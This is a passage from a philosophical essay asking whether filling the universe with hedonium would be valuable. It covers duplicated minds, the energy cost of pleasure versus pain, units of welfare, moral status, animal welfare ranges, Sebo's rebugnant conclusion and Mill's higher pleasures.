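Copying is the easiest way to fill a galaxy with bliss, because engineers only have to find and streamline the best program once. Kent similarly notes that simulating people by scanning one brain and running it *N* times would take less work than scanning *N* brains. Whether running *N* copies produces *N* times as much value depends on how we count identical experiences.

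Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, a thesis he calls Duplication. The opposite view, Unification, is that there is only one experience, with two physical bases. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so the pain is no reason to avoid making the copy. Bostrom finds this hard to believe. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. Under Unification, nothing we did could then cause any new pain or pleasure.

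Bostrom could find only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces, one at a time, until the brains have changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up at the other end of the table, though there was no moment when you moved. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there could be two experiences throughout, whichever of them is yours.

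Even if Bostrom is right about the number of experiences, Kent doubts that repeating a life adds as much value as creating a new one. Suppose we can simulate either the good life of one woman, Alice, *N* times, or the equally good lives of *N* different people, and no simulation affects anything outside itself. Kent considers the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value, which he calls replication futility, and the weaker view that it adds less than a new life would, which he calls replication inferiority. He doesn't claim to have proved either, but finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices are worth less than a billion different people.

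Kent concedes that the usual reason for diminishing value doesn't apply. An eleventh orange is worth less to us than the first because we get tired of oranges, but no Alice knows about the others, so none of them can get tired of the repetition. Replication futility also has some of the same problems as Unification. If it holds for suffering, torturing a second Alice in exactly the same way does no further harm. Someone could apply it only to happiness, but they would have to explain why suffering is different.

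Engineers couldn't get around Kent's doubt by making trivial changes to each copy. If one Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, the value of her life barely changes, so a group of nearly identical lives should be worth about as much as a group of identical ones. Kent worries about an AI that maximizes the number of simulated lives by finding the life that is easiest to simulate and running it everywhere. Hedonium is an extreme version of this, because a program without memories or surroundings has few ways to differ from its neighbours. If near-copies add little value, a galaxy of hedonium might not be worth much more than a small block of it.

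The two views also treat shared machinery differently. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise to find out when one mind becomes two. He first inserts a thin layer of insulation between the halves, then moves them apart. He argues that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to a different input without affecting the other. Duplicating single components doesn't create a second experience if their signals merge again immediately. The separate circuitry has to be extensive enough to produce an experience on its own and stay separate for long enough.

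By this test, Bostrom's shortcut of sharing machinery saves less computation than it seems to. In the example with 10% private machinery, a thousand minds would have a thousand pleasures only if that 10% could produce pleasure by itself. The shared 90% could supply signals or support, but if it also produced the feeling, there would be only one pleasure. Bostrom also allows for a fractional number of experiences, such as 0.85 or 1.78, which could occur if the insulation is imperfect or if unreliable components happen to work correctly. The fraction would make no difference to how the experience feels.

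If replication futility is true, sharing machinery between identical minds doesn't matter much, because the extra minds would add no value even on separate hardware. Only minds that differ substantially would add value. They could still share routine functions, but their differences would need separate computation, so the savings from copying one program would mostly disappear.

### What experts expect

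Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The survey asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after that first mind was created, would come from super-beneficiaries (here, minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare). The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

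Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years, or would have a commercial reason to. Some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. Other participants suggested that fast hardware could multiply experiences and that utilitarians might create such minds on purpose. One argument was that super-beneficiaries would account for either almost none of the welfare or almost all of it, since even a few would outweigh everyone else. An answer of 7.5% might then express a small chance that they account for almost all of it, rather than a prediction that they will have a modest share.

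Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. For hedonium, a bigger limitation is that the question was about the capacity of each individual mind. Caviola and Saad also told participants to ignore digital minds with much less than human capacity, which would exclude tiny programs, however numerous or efficient. Some participants doubted that super-beneficiaries would matter because welfare may grow more slowly than computing power. If those participants are right, the most efficient use of a computer is to run many of the small minds that the survey excluded.

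## Does a unit of pleasure cost as much to produce as a unit of pain?

The techniques for designing a mind to produce as much pleasure as possible could probably also be used to maximize pain. Whether a galaxy of optimized minds would be good on balance therefore depends partly on how much pleasure or pain the same amount of energy can produce. Shulman's default guess in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* was that a joule yields as many units of pleasure in hedonium as units of pain in dolorium (H = D).

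Shulman reasons that if a feeling has to be open to conscious reflection, or connected to memory and decisions, these requirements are about as demanding for pain as for pleasure. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, goes through the components of each and finds that most have an opposite in the other. An animal learns from pain not to repeat what it did, and from pleasure to repeat it. It also plans how to end pain and how to prolong pleasure. Stress hormones have no neat opposite, but software may not need hormones.

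Some theories of pleasure also suggest that pleasure and pain take similar amounts of computation. If a pleasure is a sensation that its owner wants to be feeling, a pain is presumably one that its owner wants not to be feeling, and it is hard to see why either desire would take more computation. If pleasure and pain are instead basic felt qualities, we have no idea how much computation either takes.

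### Why Shulman sets evolution aside

Human experience suggests that pain is stronger than pleasure. Tomasik notes that for most of us, no single emotional event is worth enduring torture for the same length of time. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, the philosopher Adam Shriver cites a study in which people recorded their feelings for 56 days. On days when independent raters counted about as many good events as bad ones, the participants reported more negative feeling than positive.

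Shulman and Bostrom's evolutionary argument would explain this, since an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds but can't gain nearly as much from one mating or meal.

Magnus Vinding isn't convinced by the objection that an animal sometimes wins as much as it can lose, for instance by gaining enough power to have dozens of offspring. He argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* that having that many offspring takes many separate successes, while one death is enough to prevent them all.

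Shulman accepts that evolution may have made our pains stronger, but concludes that we can learn little about hedonium from our own experience. An animal's feelings have to steer it towards reproduction, so their strength depends on what is useful. Hedonium has no behaviour to steer, so its designer can set pleasure to the maximum. This is a good reason to distrust the human evidence that D is larger than H, but it isn't evidence that they are equal. Without the human evidence, we know very little about how they compare.

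### What H = D would mean for the future

Suppose a civilization spends *h* joules on hedonium and *d* joules on dolorium. The result is good on balance, for someone who simply adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, if

*h* / *d* > D / H

When H = D, any surplus of hedonium over dolorium means that total pleasure exceeds total pain. Shulman therefore thinks the future looks good for this kind of utilitarian, since even quite weak benevolence, or a few hedonists who chose to turn themselves into hedonium, could produce that surplus.

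The conclusion is sensitive to the ratio of pain to pleasure produced per joule. If a galaxy has a 90% chance of being filled with hedonium and a 10% chance of being filled with the same amount of dolorium, the expected value per joule is 0.9H − 0.1D, where H is the pleasure per joule of hedonium and D is the pain per joule of dolorium. This is 0.8H if D equals H, zero if D is nine times H, and −1.1H if D is twenty times H. A larger D also gives more weight to any risk that a design meant for bliss produces pain instead.

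The amounts of hedonium and dolorium produced may not be independent. Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, pointed out that rivals can blackmail a faction that badly wants hedonium by threatening to make dolorium. Shulman asked in reply whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

### Are good states rarer than bad ones?

Gwern, an essayist who also commented on the post, saw no reason to expect symmetry. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, so there might also be more painful states of mind than pleasant ones. Stimulating nerves in the skin can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Gwern also argued from entropy, a measure of disorder, that if pleasure needs an ordered state and pain a disordered one, pleasure will always take more resources to create and maintain.

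Shulman agreed that a healthy body is more ordered than a damaged one, but replied that evolution attached pain to damage and an engineer doesn't have to do the same. He explained the nerves in a similar way. Damage happens at a particular place and is easy to detect, so a direct line from the skin to pain is useful. It is harder to identify what is good for an animal, so the route to pleasure is less direct.

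Gwern asked whether these minds would be cut off from the outside world. Satisfying a mind that has goals for the world and accurate information about it requires making the world meet those goals. This is a difficulty for utilitronium made of satisfied preferences, if the preferences are demanding. It doesn't affect Bostrom's blissful program, which has no goals and no senses.

Rarity is also different from the energy needed to run something. Only a tiny fraction of all possible computer files are working chess programs, which makes one hard to find but doesn't increase the energy it takes to run. In a reply to Shulman, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) notes that H and D leave out the resources needed to design the hardware and software, and that dolorium might be easier to design. A one-time design effort would add almost nothing per joule if the design were used across a whole galaxy,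 but its difficulty could still affect which of the two anyone manages to build.

### What is a unit of pleasure?

Knutsson's main objection is that Shulman never says what he is counting. As an illustration, Knutsson asks whether a joule produces more "fearons" (units of fear) or more "pridons" (units of pride). We can't answer, because nobody has said what either unit would be or what would make one equal to the other. Knutsson thinks pleasure and pain may have the same problem.

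The best-known proposed unit of pleasure, which goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, is the smallest difference in pleasure that someone can notice. A pleasure forty such steps above neutral would contain forty units. Knutsson (2016) objects that if Adam notices twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob, Adam may only be better at telling his feelings apart. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who defends a version of the proposal, replies that a classical utilitarian should accept that sensitive beings count for more.

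That reply is harder to accept for engineered minds. A program that stores its level of pleasure as a number needs 7 bits to distinguish 100 levels and 14 bits to distinguish 10,000. If each level counts as one unit of pleasure, the extra seven bits make the program's greatest possible pleasure 100 times as large. Knutsson says that a mind built to maximize noticeable differences might seem to us to have cheated.

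Even with an agreed unit, H = D wouldn't mean that the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain. H and D measure total pleasure and pain per joule, and a utilitarian designer maximizes the total, not the intensity of each experience. One joule might produce a thousand faint pleasures of one unit each in hedonium, and a single agony of a thousand units in dolorium. H and D would then be equal, although no pleasure in the hedonium would be nearly as intense as the agony.

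Shulman thinks symmetry holds if we look at the choices agents make and the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved. But to test whether equal pleasures and pains use the same number of neurons, we first need a pleasure and a pain we know to be equal. Knutsson makes the same point about an imaginary brain scanner that measures happiness. Before anyone could use it, someone would have to decide which brain process counts as twice as much suffering as another counts as happiness.

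### Putting pleasure and pain on one scale

Adding up pleasure and pain across minds requires a scale with a real zero, meaningful ratios, and a unit that is the same for every mind. For example, if Ann's suffering is −2 and Ben, Chloe and Diana each have a happiness of 1, the total of +1 means something only on such a scale.

In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* (2012), Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary, a view he calls dimensionalism. He borrows a comparison with volume from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound nothing alike, yet each has some volume. Similarly, a massage and a good detective story can both be pleasant without sharing any particular sensation. Moen adds that a single activity can move along this dimension as it continues. In his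 example, eating the first four slices of bread is pleasant, the next two are neutral, and after that eating becomes painful.

If Moen is right, it makes sense to ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. But a ranking alone doesn't supply units, a problem the LessWrong essayist's definition of valence also had. The comparison with volume is also weakest below zero, where Shulman needs it most, because no sound is quieter than silence. Moen is unsure what distinguishes an experience at the zero point from one that isn't on the scale.

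Surveys don't settle this either. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, concludes that it is reasonable for now to treat the steps on a 0–10 happiness scale as equal. But even if the steps are equal, we still don't know which point on the scale is neutral, and surveys can't measure hedonium's welfare.

Tomasik shows how arbitrary the neutral point between pleasure and pain can be in a very simple mind. Suppose a program learns from rewards between 0 and 1. A reward of 0.7 is a small pleasure if 0.5 is neutral, but a pain if 1 is neutral, in which case the program has never felt anything better than neutral. The program makes the same choices either way, provided it can't affect how long it runs.

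*Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) builds on the idea that someone can trade the intensity of an experience against its duration, which offers a way to find both a zero point and ratios of intensity. If you are indifferent between one minute of a massage and two minutes of a warm bath, the massage is twice as intense. If you would only just accept a minute of toothache to get three minutes of the bath, the toothache is three times as intense as the bath. A feeling is neutral if having more of it is no better or worse than having no extra time.

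This method can give H = D a definite meaning. Imagine a mind that can enter either the best state per joule or the worst one, and that uses the same power in both. Let *t* be the number of seconds of bliss that would only just make up for one second of agony. Then

D / H = *t*

and H = D if the mind would accept an even trade. But a mind that can weigh up such a trade needs memory, foresight and some way of comparing feelings, and those are the things a designer of hedonium would remove. A programmer could also make almost any mind announce that its bliss is worth the agony. Tomasik's condition is that the verdict has to reflect what is going on in the mind underneath.

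The method also works for only one mind at a time, because each mind's unit is arbitrary. If Eve has 3 units of pleasure and Adam has 2 units of pain, the total is +1. If we record Adam's pain in units a tenth of the size, it becomes 20 and the total becomes −17, although his pain hasn't changed. Skyrms and Narens can rank outcomes for a fixed group by multiplying the scores instead of adding them, but only if everyone has net pleasure. They found no sensible way to combine one person's pleasure with another's pain. Multiplying the scores also can't show whether adding a happy mind improves the total, which is what a builder of hedonium wants to know.

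### Two systems in the brain

Shriver thinks pleasure and pain are not two ends of one scale. People with damage to certain parts of the anterior cingulate cortex say they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them, and morphine can have a similar effect. Pleasure seems to depend on other regions, such as the ventral pallidum and the hotspots that Berridge's group mapped, so the brain doesn't produce pain by reversing the activity of its pleasure circuit.

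The separation may be less clean than this suggests. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues' patient, who had extensive damage to the anterior cingulate and the insula, was still emotionally aware of pain. Even if the machinery is separate, pleasure and pain could still lie on a single scale. A heater and an air conditioner work differently, yet both change a room's temperature, and warming the room by a degree may use a different amount of electricity than cooling it by a degree. Similarly, Moen could be right about the scale even if Shulman was wrong about the resources each takes to produce, at least for hardware modelled on the brain.

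Shriver also argues that suffering always comes with a desire for it to stop, while pleasure and desire can each occur without the other. In one experiment, former addicts chose solutions with traces of morphine although they reported no extra pleasure from them. If Shriver is right, choices are a better guide to how bad a pain is than to how good a pleasure is, which is a problem for calculating D / H from trades. Shriver doesn't conclude that the two can't be compared, because people compare them all the time, such as when they decide that a party will be worth the hangover.

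### Is pleasure only relief?

Some philosophers deny that welfare can rise above zero. Vinding suggests that cravings and needs may drive us even when we seem to be pursuing something good. On this view, eating is pleasant because it ends hunger, and the best possible state is one in which nothing bothers us. There would then be no positive welfare to set against the worst pain. H would be zero, and hedonium could achieve only an absence of disturbance, which unconscious objects already have.

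Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusually intense bliss and still says that pleasure as a positive doesn't exist. But many other people describe their own bliss as a positive. Pleasant surprises are also hard to explain on this view, since, as Moen mentions, they can come before one has had time to form any desire. A defender could say that every such pleasure removes some discomfort we hadn't noticed, but it is hard to think of a test that could disprove this.

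### Should equal amounts count equally?

Even if H = D, a unit of pain might matter more than a unit of pleasure. Tomasik grants that some possible mind could feel a pleasure as intense as torture. He imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, all with feelings of roughly equal strength, and thinks it obvious that nobody should press it.

Toby Ord objects that we should go by how good or bad things are for the beings themselves, on their own scales. Tomasik answers that a being has no single scale. Someone under extreme torture would give up all future pleasure to make it stop, while someone in extreme bliss might accept endless suffering to keep it going. Tomasik sides with the person being tortured, but admits that this is a choice and that a defender of pleasure could choose the opposite.

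Shulman suspects that people who weigh pain more heavily than pleasure would do so less if they had experienced the extremes of both. Vinding replies that most of us are just as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest pleasure, so learning more could lead us to give pain more weight or less. The philosopher Travis Timmerman thinks we should assume that good and bad are symmetrical in value unless there is an argument to the contrary. He adds that one could accept this and still doubt that welfare itself is symmetrical around its neutral point.

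It can be hard to tell which of these questions people are disagreeing about. One utilitarian might think D is ten times H and count every unit equally, while another thinks H = D but gives pain ten times as much weight as pleasure. Both will demand more than ten joules of hedonium for each joule of dolorium. Shulman proposed using the trades people would accept to distinguish ordinary utilitarians from those who lean towards reducing suffering. Knutsson objects that these trades can't show whether the dispute is about engineering or ethics.

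Knutsson suspects that how much pain or pleasure there is can't be fully separated from how much it matters. He thinks that calling a pain greater than a pleasure at least partly means that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good. If he is right, no experiment could establish that H = D, because we would have to decide how much pain matters before we could say how much of it there was.

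## Would a stripped-down mind matter as much as a human?

Even if we could measure how much pleasure a program felt, we might disagree about how much that pleasure should count next to a person's. Leaving aside whether some pleasures are better in kind than others, we can split the question into three factors:

expected moral weight = *p* × *r* × *s*

Here *p* is the probability that the program feels anything, *r* is how intense its pleasure would be as a fraction of the best human pleasure, and *s* is a multiplier for moral status, which is 1 for a typical human.

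Suppose Maya and Leo agree that a program has a 10% chance of feeling anything, and that any bliss it feels would be half as intense as the best human pleasure. Maya thinks equally intense pleasures count equally, whoever has them. Leo thinks a mind with no memory, plans or understanding has a hundredth of a human's moral status.

| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of feeling (*p*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
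| Intensity (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Status (*s*) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected moral weight | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Programs that count for as much as one person at their happiest | 20 | 2,000 |

Suppose a computer could run either one very happy human mind or a thousand of these programs. Maya values the thousand programs as much as 50 such people, so she should choose the programs. Leo values them at half of one such person, so he should choose the human. No brain scan or experiment would settle their dispute, because they already agree about what the programs probably feel.

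### Equal pleasures or degrees of status?

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan calls Maya's position unitarianism because it recognizes only one moral status, shared by people and animals. The philosopher Peter Singer is its best-known defender. Under his principle of equal consideration, a given amount of pain is equally bad in a person and in a pig. Unitarians can still treat people and pigs differently, because different things are often at stake for them. For example, a person can dread next month's operation. But if a program's bliss is as strong as a person's, a unitarian has to count it equally.

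Kagan defends the opposite view, which he calls hierarchy, in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. He argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that unless something prevents it, a being with more of them should count for more. A fly has minimal agency and perhaps some feeling, while a person has a rich mental and emotional life. Removing faculties from a mind would therefore lower its status, even if its bliss stayed the same.

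Kagan expects a workable system to have at most about half a dozen levels of status, because people couldn't apply a finer scale reliably. His rough illustration puts great apes and dolphins just below persons, and insects and spiders at the bottom. A hedonium program has no agency, so it would presumably belong at the bottom too, or lower. Kagan does give some extra status to severely impaired humans because they could have been persons. That argument might extend to hedonium made by stripping down an emulation of somebody's brain, but not to hedonium written from scratch.

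A hierarchy of moral status doesn't necessarily favour people over hedonium. Kagan mentions a scale from 1 down to 0.1 to show how easily we can imagine many levels of status. Suppose hedonium had a status of 0.1, felt pleasure as intense as ours, and ran on a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation. Even after discounting for status, it would produce 10,000 times as much pleasure per operation as a brain. Stripping down a mind would lower this ratio below a brain's only if it reduced status by a larger factor than it reduced computation, and Kagan's general argument doesn't establish how steeply status should fall.

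Kagan's main argument for hierarchy, the argument from distribution, also has little force against total utilitarians, because it relies on the view that we should give priority to whoever is worse off. Many people hold that view, but total utilitarians don't. A mouse's life contains far less welfare than a typical person's, so if mice had our status, we should apparently give them priority over most people. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice have a lower status. *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (2024) challenges the key intuition behind the argument.

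Kagan's book has met a lot of resistance. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020) rejects two of its central premises. Sebo (2019), a philosopher of animal and AI ethics, admires how well Kagan lays out the issues but disagrees with his method and therefore with his conclusions. In an online comment, the philosopher Nicolas Delon accuses Kagan of double counting. He argues that a being's capacity for welfare already affects how much it can gain or lose, so it shouldn't also determine how much each gain or loss counts.

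Delon's objection is weaker in the case of hedonium. If the program's bliss is as intense as ours, the whole discount comes from missing faculties such as planning, which haven't already been counted. But since planning contributes nothing to how the bliss feels, it is hard to see why the program's inability to plan should make its bliss matter less. Kagan can answer that such capacities are part of what gives a being moral standing, though a hedonist will disagree.

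Neither Maya nor Leo has to discount the program just for running on a chip. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. But this principle still allows Leo's discount, because a stripped-down mind lacks most of a person's functions.

### Autonomy as a separate ground of standing

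Status might also involve which duties we owe a being, which a single multiplier can't represent. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that moral standing has two separate grounds. The first is being a welfare subject, a being whose life can go better or worse for it, and this gives us duties to promote its welfare. The second is autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by rational reflection, and this gives us duties of respect, which require us to let others run their own lives even when they choose badly. For instance, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if the protein would do her good.

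Mogensen imagines an agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges sensibly and acts on her judgments, and nobody has manipulated her. But she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. Mogensen argues that nothing can be good or bad for her, because what is good for someone can't leave them feeling nothing. Yet he thinks it would be wrong to destroy any number of agents like her to give a hamster a huckleberry. Their autonomy would explain why this is wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers reacts similarly to the idea of killing "Vulcans", conscious beings who have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

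Hedonium is the reverse of Artemis, since it feels but doesn't govern itself. On Mogensen's view, it therefore has only one of the two grounds of moral standing. We could still have reason to promote its welfare, but it would make no decisions of its own for us to respect.

Whether a mind has autonomy makes a large difference to whether we may delete it. Mogensen suggests that killing a person is wrong mainly because of their autonomy, since killing seems about equally wrong whether the person is happy or depressed, young or old. If so, deleting a hedonium program, which lacks autonomy, would lose only its future pleasure, and an engineer could replace that by starting another copy. Shulman and Bostrom worry that digital minds with short lives might have strong claims to longer ones, because dying young is a great deprivation. That worry applies more clearly to minds that have plans for the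 time they would lose.

Mogensen also imagines an animal fixed to the sea bed whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. He isn't sure that it has a higher moral status than an unconscious organism growing beside it, and he thinks any difference must be small. If the tone were replaced with bliss, the animal would be very like hedonium. So if Mogensen is right, how much hedonium matters morally depends almost entirely on whether its bliss is good for it.

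### Is the bliss good for anyone?

A program with no memory, plans or lasting self may not have a life that could go well or badly. Someone who thinks only experiences matter would still value its bliss, because bliss needs a subject only while it is felt.

Cases of pain support this view. Suppose a patient forgets everything once a second and can't make plans. No decent doctor would withhold an anaesthetic on the grounds that the patient has no lasting self to benefit. The patient is still a person, with a past and a family, but pain seems bad even for a mind with neither, such as the one Mogensen imagines, which exists only for a second or two of pain.

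The rival view is that welfare belongs to a subject with a life, and that an experience benefits someone because of its place in that life. Value-fulfilment theories lend this view some support. On these theories, something is good for you if you value it under the right conditions, and on most accounts valuing involves both thought and feeling. Mogensen describes a lawyer called Stan who sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but becomes glum whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks Stan is mistaken, because small-town life doesn't move him. Hedonium, by contrast, has plenty of feeling but no thoughts about what matters, so if valuing requires both, its bliss isn't good for it. A desire theory could be easier for hedonium to satisfy, since it might need only a desire to be in its present state.

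Mogensen argues that feeling is necessary for welfare but doesn't claim that it is always enough. Anyone who says that welfare also requires a lasting self has to account for the pain of a mind that exists for only one second. They could say that the pain is bad for nobody, which is hard to believe. Or they could say that pleasure requires a lasting subject but pain doesn't, perhaps because a mind with no plans or wishes loses nothing when its bliss stops. Then a stripped-down mind could be harmed but never benefited, and there would be no reason to build one for its own sake.

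### Do more neurons mean stronger feelings?

Maya and Leo's figure for intensity was invented, and it isn't clear where a real one would come from. One proposal is to count neurons, which Shriver examined for the research organization Rethink Priorities in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so under this proposal a given improvement on a chicken's own scale of welfare would count for about 1/390 as much as the same improvement on a human's. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested weighting by neurons as a "very rough heuristic". Neuron counts can be measured, they roughly match our intuitions about which animals are intelligent, and using them is better than ignoring animals.

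Shriver gives several reasons not to rely on them:

- How much a brain can process also depends on how fast its neurons fire and how they connect. Large animals need many extra neurons just to sense and move their bodies.
- Bees do surprisingly sophisticated things with very few neurons, and it is uncertain whether intelligence affects moral weight anyway.
- A brain could gain neurons without any change in the central processes that produce pleasure and pain. Most leading theories of consciousness don't link the number of neurons to the amount of consciousness.
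- If some ability matters morally and takes a minimum number of neurons, we can look for the ability directly.

Someone might argue that larger brains matter more because they are more conscious. Chalmers has suggested that ants might have a minimal degree of consciousness and so a minimal moral status. But Mogensen points out that many philosophers doubt whether consciousness comes in degrees, and that even those who accept the idea aren't sure what the degrees would consist in. Rethink Priorities concludes that neuron counts shouldn't be the only measure of moral weight but are worth combining with others.

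If welfare were strictly proportional to the number of neurons, hedonium would lose most of its appeal. A mind with a thousandth of our neurons would have a thousandth of our welfare, so making minds smaller would gain nothing. The case for stripping them down requires either that small minds feel more per neuron than large ones or that only some neurons count. Shriver considers the possibility that only neurons in regions responsible for pleasure and pain contribute to moral weight. If so, a designer could leave out the rest without reducing a mind's moral weight.

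### What Rethink Priorities found about animals

*Welfare Range Estimates* is based on research Rethink Priorities did on 11 farmed species between May 2021 and October 2022. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at one time. The researchers assumed hedonism and unitarianism, so they did not discount any animal's welfare because of its moral status.

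Because nobody can directly measure how intense a chicken's pain is, the researchers looked for indirect signs. They started from theories that pleasure and pain help animals evaluate things, choose between them and learn. They then searched the scientific literature for about a hundred traits related to these functions, such as whether an animal can learn to suppress a response that used to earn it a reward. They combined the results from several models, then adjusted them for the chance that each species is sentient and for how quickly it might experience time. Some of the results are below, with humans at 1.

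| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

The median estimate of chickens' welfare range is about 130 times the estimate based on neuron count alone. But the uncertainty intervals are very wide, and the researchers call their estimates placeholders. They also find it implausible that bees have larger welfare ranges than salmon, but they kept that result because they had no principled way to correct it.

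These figures are roughly *p* × *r*, since they already include the probability of sentience. A technical document from the project, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, puts the average probability at 0.925 for pigs and 0.466 for bees. Leo could still multiply the figures by a discount for status. Rethink Priorities accepts that some discount would be reasonable if unitarianism were false, though it considers hierarchy very hard to defend.

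The project gives some support to the idea that small brains can have strong feelings. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, its researchers are 65% confident that the welfare ranges of the pigs, chickens and fish they studied are within a factor of ten of ours. But we can't extend their method to hedonium. A program that never learns or chooses anything would lack nearly every trait on their list. This wouldn't show that its bliss was faint, because its feelings, unlike an animal's, don't have to guide behaviour.

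### Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion"

Enough tiny minds can outweigh us even if each has only weak feelings. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) adapts a problem that Parfit raised about human populations. Most of us would say that a population of two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each is better than one of a million people with a million units each. If we keep doubling the population while taking one unit from each person, the total nearly doubles at almost every step, but we end up with an enormous population whose members have one unit each. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that we should choose this population.

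In Sebo's version, the enormous population consists of ants or other small animals. If we had to choose between humans and ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, a utilitarian should choose the ants, other things being equal.

Sebo accepts this implication in theory, which he thinks is better than giving up hedonism, the adding up of welfare, or the duty to produce the best outcome. He says every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and human self-interest and prejudice against other species would make this one seem implausible even if it were true. That is a fair reason to distrust our reaction, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many people dislike Parfit's version just as much and everyone in it is human.

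Sebo expects utilitarians to avoid part of the conclusion in practice. We know much less about how to give good lives to insects than to humans, especially since many insects have huge numbers of offspring that mostly die young. We also don't know whether insects' lives are good on balance. Humanity's survival may matter more than the number of insects alive today, because humans will probably determine how many sentient beings exist in the distant future and how well they live. Sebo also thinks utilitarians should respect rights and relationships in practice. Even so, he wants us to give much more weight to small animals in decisions about things like farming and deforestation.

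These practical reasons are weaker against hedonium. A program doesn't have offspring that starve, and an engineer would at least try to make its feelings pleasant. Protecting humanity's future doesn't avoid the conclusion either, because a utilitarian might want humanity to survive partly so that it can create such minds later. Sebo imagines large, solar-powered networks of artificial minds that feel pleasure, and thinks they could plausibly be far more numerous and better off than any biological population.

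Even if stripped-down minds probably feel nothing, their total expected pleasure could still exceed that of the humans they replace. Suppose a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of feeling pleasure, and its pleasure would be a millionth as intense as a human's. Then 10¹⁵ such programs have the same expected pleasure as one human, and a large enough civilization could run far more than that for each human it gave up. Sebo calls this kind of case "Pascal's bugging". His example is nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each, which may together have most of the neurons on Earth. One could avoid the conclusion by ignoring extremely small probabilities, but that means giving up part of standard decision theory.

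Leo's discount doesn't avoid the conclusion either. He requires a hundred times as many programs as Maya does before they outweigh a given human population, but he must agree with her once there are enough. To reject the conclusion no matter how many programs there are, he would have to give them no weight at all or stop adding up welfare across minds.

If small minds can feel as intensely as we do, a galaxy of hedonium is less like Parfit's case, because its inhabitants would have blissful lives rather than lives barely worth living. Like Shulman and Bostrom, Sebo doubts that human-sized minds would be a utilitarian's best choice. He adds that humans would look like utility monsters to a vast population of much smaller minds.

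## Are complex pleasures worth more than simple ones?

Maya gives equally intense pleasures equal weight, but even she could prefer one happy person to a thousand blissful programs if a person's pleasures were better *as pleasures* in some way other than intensity. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British utilitarian, gives the best-known defence of this idea in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*.

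### Mill's competent judges

Mill was responding to critics of Jeremy Bentham, such as Thomas Carlyle, who called utilitarianism a "pig philosophy". Bentham, an earlier utilitarian, held that the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and how long it lasts. The philosopher Roger Crisp (1997), in a guide to Mill's book, illustrates this view with whisky. Suppose a minute of drinking an ordinary blend is worth 1 unit, and a minute of a fine malt, which is twice as intense, is worth 2. Three minutes of the blend are then worth 3 units, and three minutes of the malt 6. If your greed for the malt embarrasses you in front of your host, and the embarrassment takes away 4 units, the malt leaves you with only 2, so Bentham's view favors the blend. On this view, enough of any pleasure can match the value of any other.

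Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he thought, we should ask people who have experienced both. If almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more valuable. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that their nature is capable of, its quality is so much higher that quantity hardly matters. Mill expected these judges to rank the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling above those of the body.

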